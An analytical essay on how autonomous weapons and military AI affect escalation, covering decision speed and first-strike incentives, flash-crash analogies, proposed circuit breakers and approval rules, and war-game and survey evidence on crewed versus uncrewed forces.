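Attackers benefit from speed too. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, examined the consequences in *When Speed Kills* (2019). According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focused on how autonomous weapons may speed up operations and reduce human control over battlefield choices. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz applies the same argument about speed to nuclear-armed states.

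A force that acts faster than its enemy can respond may win before the enemy has organised a defence. But the enemy may have fast machines too. Sullivan, in *NTI Seminar*, reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can also mean losing sooner.

Leaders may then fear losing so quickly that they have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, or being killed before they can make one. This makes waiting seem dangerous, so they might strike first or arrange for their forces to respond with less involvement from them. Horowitz gives two examples of such arrangements. Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. Under pre-delegation, leaders authorize lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Both make it easier for a false alarm to start a nuclear war.

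Horowitz also expects leaders under time pressure to rely more on rapid, intuitive thinking and less on slower deliberation, a distinction he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He notes that leaders respond to how fast they believe war has become, so they may adopt a dangerous policy because of a rival's weapon that doesn't work.

### The first-strike threshold

A simple calculation shows how speed can make a first strike more attractive. In this example, a government wants nothing from its rival except not to be attacked. If it waits, it loses 0 when the rival also waits and 100 when the rival strikes. If it strikes first, it loses 60 whatever the rival was planning, because the rival will still do some damage in the war that follows.

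If the government puts the chance of an attack at *s*, the expected cost of waiting is 100*s*. Striking first costs less if

100*s* > 60, or *s* > 60%

Suppose autonomous weapons halve the loss from striking first to 30, because they destroy more of the rival's forces in the first hour. The threshold falls to 30 per cent. A government that puts the chance of attack at 40 per cent would have waited before but now strikes, even though it has not become more aggressive or more suspicious of its rival.

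In general, the threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck while waiting. The effect of speed therefore depends on which loss it changes, and for whom.

| What speed does | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck | Striking first pays if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Makes the government's own first strike more effective | 30 | 100 | 30% |
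| Makes both sides' first strikes more effective | 30 | 150 | 20% |
| Improves the government's attack and its defence | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Improves only defences, on both sides | 60 | 50 | Never |

In the last row, a government does better to wait even if it is certain of an attack. Fast defences on only one side are less reassuring, because the rival may think they would let the other side attack more safely.

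Each side's fear can also increase the other's. If the rival learns that the government's threshold has fallen to 30 per cent, it may prepare to strike, which would raise the government's estimate of *s*. The two sides then reach the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" at a lower level of suspicion.

The calculation probably overstates the temptation to strike first between nuclear powers. If the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons after any attack, the loss from striking first might be 95 rather than 30, and drones would do little to change that. This fits Horowitz's conclusion that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed.

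### Reasons to doubt the argument

Horowitz gives several reasons why leaders may resist the pressure. Armed forces like to keep full control of their weapons, especially the most destructive ones, and leaders dislike tying their own hands. Nuclear war plans already allow for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so a quick defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. (This is less reassuring if conventional and nuclear forces share command networks, because an attack on one could disable the other.)

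Speed can also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and analysts need 6 minutes to recognise the launch. Reliable software that recognises it in 1 minute would give leaders 19 minutes instead of 14. The danger comes from using the extra 5 minutes to retaliate sooner.

One experiment tested whether a rival's AI makes leaders more likely to escalate. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two war games held in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear power during a crisis over an ally. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups with otherwise identical briefings, but only one group knew how much AI the rival had. Each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures.

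The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. In both, more than 60 per cent of players combined several kinds of measures, and discussions focused on how to calm the crisis without seeming weak. CSIS points out that nobody had properly tested earlier claims that AI would cause escalation.

The result is weak evidence against the idea that AI automatically makes leaders reckless. Each group had only about 15 players, so the share choosing a particular option would have had to differ between groups by roughly 35 percentage points to be statistically significant. The players also had time to talk between moves, so the games did not put them under the pressure that worries Horowitz. Players did escalate in the RAND war game that informed Wong and colleagues' study.

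### How two automated forces could escalate by themselves

Even calm leaders might lose control if their machines respond to each other too quickly. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together during a severe crisis. Each side's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack, by evading or perhaps by firing back before it loses its drones. But the software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, or a sudden turn for the start of an attack.

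Suppose blue's drones have orders to jam any radar that locks on to them and to return fire, and red's drones have orders to fire at the source of any jamming. Each rule makes sense by itself. Then a red drone turns to avoid a bird, and its radar happens to lock on to a blue drone. Blue jams, red fires and blue fires back. If each step takes half a second, the two sides are exchanging fire within two seconds, before either commander knows that anything is wrong.

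Neither side could have found this problem by testing its own drones, because neither had the other's software. Leys adds that a government may not be able to predict when its own system would fire the first shot. He does not expect the uncertainty to shrink with experience, because both sides keep replacing old systems with new ones that interact differently.

Similar loops occur in ordinary commerce. Altmann and Sauer describe how two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. This can happen if one program matches its competitor's price and the other charges 25 percent more. Under those rules, a $100 book would pass $23.7 million after 56 rounds. The Amazon loop took weeks, nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

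### The flash crash of 2010

A faster and more costly loop occurred in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. Leading share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written two books on military AI, asked in an interview with 80,000 Hours whether armies could have a similar "flash war".

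The crash began with a large sale of E-Minis, contracts whose value follows an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the seller's program was selling 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts but soon started selling them, often to each other. This increased the trading volume, so the seller's program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If the traders' trades with each other raised the volume to 40,000, it would sell 3,600, even though no new buyers had arrived.

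A circuit breaker, an automatic rule that halts trading when prices move too sharply, stopped the fall. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the five-second pause with giving buyers time to return. The price had dropped by more than 1 per cent in the half-second before the pause, and CME Group's figures show that it rose by more than 40 points afterwards. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original program kept selling for about six more minutes. The pause therefore broke the loop without anyone having to find the program that started it.

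The trouble then spread to individual shares. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* describes how falling prices triggered pauses in the trading systems of firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares. These separate pauses left other traders with fewer buyers, whereas the E-Mini pause had restored order by applying to everyone at once.

### Where the comparison fails

A stock exchange can halt all its trading at once, but no one can halt all the forces on a battlefield. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* identifies this lack of central control as the main obstacle to military circuit breakers. Market halts depend on existing institutions. The four halts in American share trading in March 2020 followed rules common to all the exchanges, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working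 Group* (2021).

The damage is also harder to undo. Share prices recovered the same afternoon, and exchanges can cancel trades that were clearly mistakes. But the sinking of a ship can't be reversed, and a government whose sailors have died will be under pressure to retaliate even if it believes the attack was an accident.

A military pause would need to be longer too. Five seconds was enough for traders and their programs to enter new orders, but Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* reports that people who think for less than a minute tend to overlook contradictory information and suppress their doubts. Even with more time, people do not always calm things down. Human investors made the 2010 crash worse by selling their own shares, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

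These differences make a flash war look worse than a flash crash, but others make it less likely. A trading program is built to trade and can do so thousands of times a minute, whereas a weapon has limited ammunition and commanders can set it to hold fire in uncertain cases. The flash crash is good evidence that sensible programs can combine to produce a result that none of their owners wanted, but it provides little evidence of how often armed machines would do so.

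### Fast decisions and slow weapons

But weapons still have to travel. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, taking a millisecond rather than a minute to decide to launch it hardly changes when it lands. The defender usually gains little by responding sooner than the weapon's flight time requires, and can use the time to check for a false alarm.

The table shows how much of the available warning time a minute of thought would use. The flight times for ballistic missiles come from Altmann and Sauer, and the other rows are illustrative.

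| Threat | Time before it takes effect | Share used by one minute's thought |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ballistic missile | 10 to 30 minutes | 3 to 10% |
| Drone 50 km away, flying at 150 km/h | 20 minutes | 5% |
| Missile 30 km away, flying at 2 km per second | 15 seconds | More than all of it |
| Missile from a drone 2 km away, flying at 1 km per second | 2 seconds | More than all of it |
| Jamming or cyberattack | Often less than a second | More than all of it |

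The objection holds for the first two rows, which include the most destructive weapons, but not for forces at close quarters or for cyber and electronic attacks, where commanders also have the best reasons to delegate.

A fast exchange between automated systems can also start a slower conflict between governments. Suppose an automatic cyber counterattack spreads into a network that carries a rival's nuclear warnings. The rival's leaders may have plenty of time to think, but they may have lost some of their sensors and suspect that someone disabled them on purpose. The objection also doesn't fully answer Horowitz, whose argument depends on leaders' fear of a quick defeat. A government would still find a three-day war frighteningly fast, even though computers act much faster.

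### Machine speed for defence only

Commanders could allow machines to shoot down incoming weapons automatically but require a person to approve any attack on the people or launchers that sent them. This would keep most of the benefit for denial. In the example of the two swarms, red's drones could shoot down incoming missiles but could not respond to jamming by firing at blue's drones without a person's approval, which would stop the loop.

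The defender gives up quick counterattacks, and this can put it at a disadvantage in a long exchange. A ship that carries 20 interceptors and fires two at each incoming missile will run out after ten missiles. If the rival has more than ten, the captain needs to destroy the launcher, which can move or fire again while the captain waits for approval.

The line between defence and attack is also less clear than it sounds. Altmann and Sauer note that some advanced systems already fire automatically at the source of incoming fire. Work doubted that American restraint would last if a rival delegated more to machines. Rodriguez quotes him asking how the United States would respond to competitors whose machines made bad decisions faster. The answer may be to match their speed in missile defence, but in an attack that would take an hour to arrive anyway, a faster decision has little advantage if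 it is a bad one.

### Limits on area and duration

A second approach is to let machines act quickly only in a small area and for a short time. Missile defences already work roughly like this, because they stay in one place or on one ship and perform a narrow set of actions.

Limiting the area and duration of patrols reduces the number of misleading signs of attack that a force is likely to encounter. Suppose drones encounter an average of one such sign for every 100,000 square kilometres they patrol for an hour. If they patrol 10,000 square kilometres for a day, they will encounter 2.4 signs on average and have about a 91 per cent chance of encountering at least one. If they patrol 1,000 square kilometres for two hours, that chance is about 2 per cent.

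Limits on where and how long drones can operate reduce their reach and endurance. They can protect a convoy or a base, but they can't spend days searching for mobile launchers. A rival who discovers the limits can stay just outside the area or wait until the time runs out. Commanders can make this harder by changing the times and places, but a rival who doesn't know where the drones are is also more likely to run into them by accident.

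### Built-in pauses

Brown, Gould and Hamilton, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, propose a military version of the circuit breaker. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation based on, for example, the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If this measure rose too quickly, all autonomous weapons and AI decision aids would pause or scale back offensive action. Reconnaissance would continue, so that commanders could see what was happening.

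The scheme could help an aggressor who achieves its aims before the pause begins. If troops seize an island in twenty minutes and the pause starts just afterwards, it protects their gains. Brown and his co-authors suggest ways to detect subtler aggression and rules that let defenders respond proportionately. They accept that defenders might still suffer short-term defeats and think this is worth it to stop a skirmish from becoming a wider war, though a small state that could lose all its territory in the first day might disagree.

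One side can also build pauses into its own forces without an agreement. This would stop some loops, since a machine that holds fire gives the other side's machines nothing to respond to. But a rival that is really attacking gets a minute without return fire, and may trigger the pause deliberately for that reason. The pause is therefore safer if it applies only to offensive fire and leaves missile defences running.

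### Human approval before the first shot or a border crossing

Commanders could also require a person's approval only at the moments when a crisis is most likely to become a war. Machines could patrol, track targets and get into position by themselves, but they couldn't fire the first shot until a person approved it. After that, they could fight at full speed.

This gives up the advantage of shooting first. Under Lanchester's square law, if two forces have 200 identical aircraft each and one loses 10 before its commander approves a response, the other wins with about 62 left. Losses could be lower in practice, since the square law often exaggerates the value of numbers, but a commander would still be reluctant to accept them. Letting the machines evade, jam and intercept while they wait would reduce these losses. But jamming can provoke a response, as it did in the example of the two swarms.

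Under a border rule, machines could respond quickly to an invasion but would need approval to pursue the invaders home. This protects assurance better than a rule about the first shot, because it limits what the machines can do even after fighting has begun. But it lets the rival launch missiles safely from its own territory while the defender's leaders decide. The rule is also hard to apply at sea or in disputed territory, where the two sides may disagree about where the border is.

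Both kinds of approval depend on the person having time to judge. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law imagines an AI system that reports Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan and offers several responses. With only minutes to act and no way to verify the report, the commander might simply accept the machine's judgement. Asking for approval when the machines first move into position would be more useful than asking once missiles are in the air.

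Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, that would not limit how fast machines react. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about where and how they deploy systems that use machine learning. In the first-strike calculation, the agreement is meant to lower *s* by giving each side an explanation other than an attack for strange behaviour. Governments would give up some secrecy in return. But explanations take minutes or hours, so they would help only if both sides could hold their machines back for that long.

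## Should people or machines stand in the front line?

Commanders have to choose whether to put people or machines within range of enemy fire. A navy can patrol disputed waters with a destroyer and its crew of 300, or with uncrewed boats that officers supervise from a distant base. The boats keep sailors out of danger, but a crew's exposure to danger may help deter a rival, who knows that killing sailors is likely to bring a stronger response than sinking machines.

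### The RAND war game

Wong and colleagues at RAND came up against this problem in the war game behind *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, although their main interest was speed. Yuna Wong, who led the work, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China had become the dominant power in its region. The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous systems and AI. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the moves in order:

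1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the AI system that advised China's commanders. The carrier was not very modern, so this did little harm.
2. Japan and the United States held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched.
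3. On instructions from its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship went down.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard.
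6. China fired missiles at the two fleets near the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range and China declared victory. The American side said that it would next have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

The researchers wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. That is roughly what happened until the submarine sank. Wong told RAND that the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that the game was different afterwards.

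China may have thought it was taking little risk by attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft. Its opponents had given no clear sign of how much they would tolerate, and when their patience ran out, they killed a submarine crew. The uncrewed machines contributed to this inadvertent escalation by making the early attacks look harmless.

According to RAND's summary of the study, crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, yet replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. These lessons seem to conflict, but both could be true if a rival thinks mainly about what would happen after an attack, while an ally thinks mainly about whether the forces stay.

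Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. It is hard to tell whether this worked. China did not attack during the exercises, when the warships' missile defences were on full autonomy, but it may not have wanted to anyway. It later fired missiles at the fleets around the same islands. In a real crisis, the owner would have to announce such a setting because a rival can't see it, and the announcement could be a bluff.

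All this comes from one game, and different players might have stopped after the failed blockade or gone to war over the cargo ship. The game shows that a conflict could plausibly develop this way, but not how likely that is.

### Who decides and who is in danger

RAND's researchers explained the result by looking at whether people or machines mainly made each side's decisions and which were mainly in harm's way. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation reports the researchers' judgement on the two combinations that appeared in the game. The table's other two entries extend the same reasoning.

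| | Mostly machines in harm's way | Mostly people in harm's way |
|---|---|---|
| **People decide** | Escalation is least likely and mistakes cost least (Japan and the United States in the game) | People have time to reconsider, but each loss creates pressure to retaliate |
| **Machines decide** | Mistakes happen quickly, but the losses are easier to accept | Escalation is most likely and mistakes cost most (China in the game) |

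People who make the decisions can notice that something is wrong and stop, and a country that loses machines rather than people has less reason to retaliate. Japan and the United States kept people in charge of decisions and put machines at risk, while China left many decisions to AI and put a crewed submarine where its opponents could sink it.

But Japan and the United States also lost the initiative. Their human decision-makers were trying to understand a rival whose moves came partly from software, and they could wait because the early losses were only machines. This let China choose when to escalate. China lost a submarine and its crew, but the Japanese and US fleets were withdrawing when the game ended.

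The force least likely to escalate is not necessarily the best deterrent. If a rival expects a mild response to each small attack, it can make a series of them. However, one game can't separate the effect of the forces from the temperament of the players. Perhaps the people playing China were more aggressive and would have taken the initiative with any equipment.

### Why risking lives might deter

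The idea that endangered soldiers deter an attack predates drones. In his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops could do in West Berlin, where the Soviet army vastly outnumbered them. "Bluntly, they can die", he answered, in a passage that *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) quotes. Their deaths, he argued, would force Washington into the war.

Strategists call such a garrison a tripwire force. It is too small to stop an attack or slow it much, but it deters one by making a larger intervention more likely. Sacks notes that the strategist Glenn Snyder compared it to a plate-glass window, because an attacker can't get through without visibly breaking it.

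A tripwire could force a government to act by putting its reputation at stake and by making voters want revenge. A government that doesn't respond when its soldiers are killed shows other rivals that they can attack its allies too, and voters who are angry about the deaths may punish a leader who does nothing.

A government that loses 50 drones can order 50 more, and few voters will demand a war over them. Of the two kinds of costly signal, an uncrewed garrison can still provide sunk costs, because the owner pays for it in advance, but it does much less to tie the owner's hands.

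Suppose a government values an ally's freedom at either 100 or 20, and its rival doesn't know which. On the same scale, the money, political trouble and risk to lives involved in sending a brigade add up to 30. Only a government that values the ally's freedom at 100 would send one, so when the brigade arrives, the rival learns that it faces a determined opponent. For drones, the total is 5. The government would send them whether it valued the ally's freedom at 100 or 20, so the rival learns nothing from them about how much the ally matters.

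### How well do tripwires work?

*The Truth About Tripwires* gives several reasons to doubt that soldiers' deaths force governments into wars. If they don't, replacing the soldiers with machines weakens deterrence less than Schelling's argument implies.

Americans have often accepted the deaths of their troops without demanding a wider war. The United States eventually withdrew from both Beirut and Mogadishu after attacks killed American peacekeepers there, in 1983 and 1993 respectively. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 people. President Franklin Roosevelt did not retaliate, and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent, which suggests that many young men felt more fear than anger.

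An attacker may also expect to win before help arrives. Driving it out once it has dug in is much harder than defending the territory would have been. In a 2016 RAND war game about the Baltic states, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. A tripwire can guarantee outrage on the first day, but by the fourth day the government has to decide whether to start a major offensive to retake the territory.

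Even the West Berlin garrison, the classic example of a successful tripwire, may not have deterred an attack, because Eastern-bloc archives opened after Schelling wrote indicate that Stalin and Khrushchev never planned to invade the city. Reiter (2025), in *Tripwire Force Deployments*, adds that the Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations did not send small forces to Europe to act as tripwires. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, the American government worried that soldiers' deaths might drag it into a war and took steps to make them less likely, so it seems to have believed in the tripwire effect and wanted to avoid it.

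Survey experiments suggest the same. Researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different accounts of a crisis and compare their answers. In results that the American political website Hot Air republished in 2018, support for defending a country rose by about 3 percentage points when people read that tens of thousands of American troops were stationed there. A few thousand troops had about the same effect. An alliance treaty raised support by about 5 points, more than any number of troops did.

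These figures compare countries with and without American troops. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) finds that an attack on the troops raises support for escalation only modestly. Respondents' answers fit a wish for revenge better than a concern for reputation. *The tripwire effect* (2023), which also tested Americans' opinions, concludes that the effect is, at best, far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

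The evidence is mixed. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that a small force does make it harder for a defender to back down, because of nationalism. An experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who backed down from a threat if 20 Americans had already died. Survey answers about a hypothetical war are also a poor guide to how the public would feel after real deaths. But a planner shouldn't assume that a few hundred soldiers commit a country to war, or that removing them ends the commitment.

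Forces seem to deter an attack when they can affect its outcome. *The Truth About Tripwires* contrasts 1949, when a substantial American force was in South Korea and the North held back, with 1950, when only a small force remained and the North invaded. Other things also changed between those years, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the inference is right, though, machines that make an attack likely to fail could replace much of what the departing soldiers contributed to deterrence.

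### Zegart's case for cheap fights

The political scientist Amy Zegart goes further and argues that drones can make a threat more believable because using them costs so little. Her *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014) divides the cost of a signal into blood, treasure and political will. A government that sends ground troops bears all three costs, which shows that it is willing to start fighting, but not that it will still be fighting in three years, when casualties have mounted and voters have lost patience.

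Drones make it easier for the government to keep up its strikes. At the time of the essay, a Reaper drone cost about $12 million, roughly a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter. That was less than the cost of keeping six American service members in Afghanistan for a year, at about $2.1 million each. Drone strikes also put no pilot in danger, and public support is easier to maintain. A threat to continue the strikes for as long as necessary is therefore believable.

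This argument concerns *q*, the rival's estimate of the chance that the defender will carry out its threat. Suppose a ground war would do the rival 200 units of harm, but the rival sees only a 20 per cent chance that the defender would fight one. The expected harm is then 40 units. A drone campaign would do only 60 units of harm, but the rival thinks it is 80 per cent likely, which makes the expected harm 48. The milder threat therefore deters slightly more.

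Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign military officers attending the US National Defense University and Naval War College between 2015 and 2017. The resulting article, *Cheap fights, credible threats*, finds that costly signals are less credible than theorists assumed and that drones offer new ways to show resolve. It names three advantages of drones for coercion: they can keep fighting through long conflicts, they make precise punishment certain, which can affect an adversary psychologically, and they change the relative costs of war.

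Zegart limits the claim to future drones that resemble uncrewed fighter jets, and to states with armed drones confronting states without them, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. If a capable rival's air defences halve the damage in the example, the drone threat counts for 24, well below the ground war's 40. If both sides have drones, both can sustain a long fight, so neither can count on outlasting the other.

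The survey also measured what officers said would persuade them, and it included no leaders who had to decide whether to give in. Officers who study at American military colleges probably come mostly from friendly countries, and may judge American threats differently from officers in Beijing or Tehran.

Critics add that drones are bad at assurance. In the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), Grieco and Hutto argue that constant surveillance and low-risk strikes change how a terrorist group weighs risks and benefits, but make it harder to signal a clear threat or promise restraint convincingly. People who live under drones all day have little reason to believe that the strikes will stop if they behave. The study is about counterterrorism, but the problem should be similar for states, since a weapon that can be used in retaliation at little risk can also be used without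 provocation at little risk.

Zegart and the older theory can both be right, because they concern different threats. Drones make their owner's threat to use them believable, but they are little evidence that it would also send an army, risk its ships or accept a nuclear danger for the sake of an ally. That limitation matters mainly when the rival can withstand a drone campaign, because the rival must then judge what the owner would do next.

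### What officers do after losing a drone

The best experimental evidence on crewed and uncrewed losses comes from *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022). Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

The crisis involved two fictional countries, Katunia and Dakastan, which were in a territorial dispute. Katunia used a missile to shoot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in the airspace of Dakastan, an American ally. The teams read the same scenario except for the type of aircraft and whether anyone died. Four teams read that it was a Predator drone, and three read that it was an MC-12, a small crewed aircraft, and that all four people aboard had died.

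| What the team did or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost an aircraft and its crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces to the wreckage | 1, and only if it was easy | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried that a weak response would harm America's reputation | 3 | 2 |

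Seven teams is a very small sample, but the split is striking. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes regardless of what they lost, the chance that those three were the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35.

The players' discussions help explain the difference. One drone team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator", and a player joked about sending Katunia a bill. In a team whose aircraft had a crew, an Army colonel said "the gloves are off". But the players mostly talked about practical matters such as preventing further attacks, so anger was only part of the explanation.

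The last row of the table, which is important for deterrence, shows that players who lost a drone worried about looking weak roughly as often as those who lost a crew. But they found less drastic ways to respond, such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, a show of force near the border, or fighter escorts for later drone flights. One of these teams also threatened strikes if Katunia did it again.

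Lin-Greenberg checked the result by surveying 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived and was rescued or captured. So officers seem to care about more than deaths and to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as a different kind of act.

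The experiments have limits. The participants were American military personnel, but elected leaders make the final decision and may care more about public opinion. Nobody played Katunia, so the teams never had to deal with its next move. The Predator is remotely piloted, so the results concern machines with nobody aboard rather than machines that decide for themselves. A country might respond even more mildly to losing an autonomous aircraft if it suspected that the aircraft had strayed across the border by mistake.

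These results seem to conflict with the tripwire surveys. All three teams that lost a crew wanted to strike back, but in the surveys, attacks on American troops raised support for escalation only modestly. One explanation is that the responses differed in scale. One team chose to destroy a single missile launcher, while the tripwire theory depends on a country entering a war. The deaths of a few service members may make limited retaliation very likely but a major war only a little more likely. If so, putting a crew on an aircraft would help deter attacks on it, but would do little to convince a rival that America would fight for an ally's survival.

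Deaths don't guarantee even a limited retaliatory strike. North Korea killed 31 Americans in 1969 when it shot down a reconnaissance plane. The United States responded with a massive mobilisation, as Lin-Greenberg notes, but did not attack.

### Why a mild response may invite more attacks

A rival can work out that shooting down a drone is less dangerous than shooting down a pilot. Another of Lin-Greenberg's war games showed that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to attack a rival's drones. Altmann and Sauer warned that the drones' owner may also use force more readily. In a talk reported by Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg expected conflicts to become more frequent but generally less intense as a result.

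Whether replacing crewed patrols with drones makes a serious clash more or less likely depends on how often a rival attacks and how likely each attack is to lead to military strikes. Suppose a rival attacks crewed patrols once every ten years, and each attack has a 50 per cent chance of leading to strikes. Strikes then happen about once in 20 years. If drones replace the crews, that chance might fall to 5 per cent. But if the rival now attacks twice a year, strikes happen about once in ten years, twice as often as before.

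Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show why an experiment on single incidents can't settle the question, because the answer also depends on how often a rival attacks. In this example, a rival would have to attack more than ten times as often to cancel the benefit of using drones. An increase that large may or may not be realistic.

The owner may also lose patience. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to bring stronger responses, especially once the losses interfere with operations, and thinks states with small drone fleets will reach this point sooner. A large stock of attritable systems delays that point, which gives both sides more room for mistakes but also gives the rival more time to get used to shooting. The RAND game showed what can happen if the rival then crosses the owner's limit before learning where it is.

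Owners can reduce this danger by deciding beforehand how they will respond to the loss of a machine. They might announce that they will answer each attack by destroying one of the attacker's machines or unoccupied launchers. This threat is limited enough to be believable, and carrying it out would kill nobody. But such targets are hard to find because most launchers have crews nearby. One of Lin-Greenberg's teams proposed fighter escorts, which discourage attacks more strongly but put pilots back in danger, removing much of the reason for using drones.

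Some incidents will be collisions rather than attacks, and rules can prevent some of them. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop game by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution about American and Chinese plans to send large numbers of uncrewed vessels and aircraft into the Pacific. The resulting report urges Washington to lead in creating rules to keep the two countries' machines from colliding. Such rules would also make deliberate attacks easier to recognise, since a rival that hit a drone following a known pattern would find it harder to call the collision an accident.

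### The Russian and American drone losses of 2015 and 2019

Two incidents between Russia and Turkey come close to a natural experiment. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Lin-Greenberg reports that Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia then launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, but didn't strike Turkey, a NATO member. The moral-hazard argument would predict a second Turkish attack after Russia ignored the first, though Turkey may have had quite different reasons for it.

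On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, when tensions were high over the nuclear agreement that President Donald Trump had abandoned. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident could have started a wider war, and that it didn't because the aircraft was a drone. The Global Hawk had cost about $130 million, far more than most crewed aircraft, but Trump stressed the lack of casualties, saying "We had nobody in the drone." He said that a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack.

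This supports Lin-Greenberg's argument, since a very expensive loss led to a restrained response, but the restraint was not automatic. Trump wrote on Twitter the next day that he had stopped an attack on three sites ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him that 150 people would die. He considered that disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. The absence of a crew gave him a reason to stop, but the operation was already under way, and another president might have let it go ahead.

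In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed a militia backed by Iran, bombed it two days later, and killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani on 3 January 2020. Other events came in between, including a violent protest at the American embassy in Baghdad, so the contractor's death alone doesn't explain the killing of Soleimani. Still, the United States responded to that death with airstrikes, which it had not done after losing a $130 million drone.

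### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a harder test, because both countries have nuclear weapons and both used many drones. It began on 7 May, when India struck Pakistani territory in response to an attack that had killed 26 people in Kashmir. Pakistan shot down Indian fighter jets that night. Over the next few days the two sides sent drones across the border, and India's military said Pakistan used 300 to 400 in one night. On 10 May each side attacked the other's air bases, and they agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

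As Lin-Greenberg's experiments would suggest, neither government treated the loss of its own drones as a reason for a larger war. But the drones didn't keep the conflict small, since attacks on air bases followed within days. His findings concern how an owner reacts to losing a drone. A country attacked by drones may lose people even though the attacker can't, and the findings don't predict how that country will react when the drones arrive over its cities and military bases.

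The case can't show whether drones slowed the escalation or contributed to it. Without drones, the two governments might have moved to missiles sooner, or they might have stopped after the first night because the only remaining options were too dangerous. People had also died before the drone exchanges began, so the conflict was not between machines alone.

### What allies should want

An ally that depends on a stronger country's protection has to decide whether to ask for soldiers or machines. In *Rethinking Reassurance*, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg discuss Poland's request for a permanent American base, which the Polish president wanted to call Fort Trump. They argue that stationing thousands of American troops in Poland isn't the best way to convince NATO allies that America will defend them. They would replace vulnerable ground forces with advanced uncrewed weapons and offshore forces.

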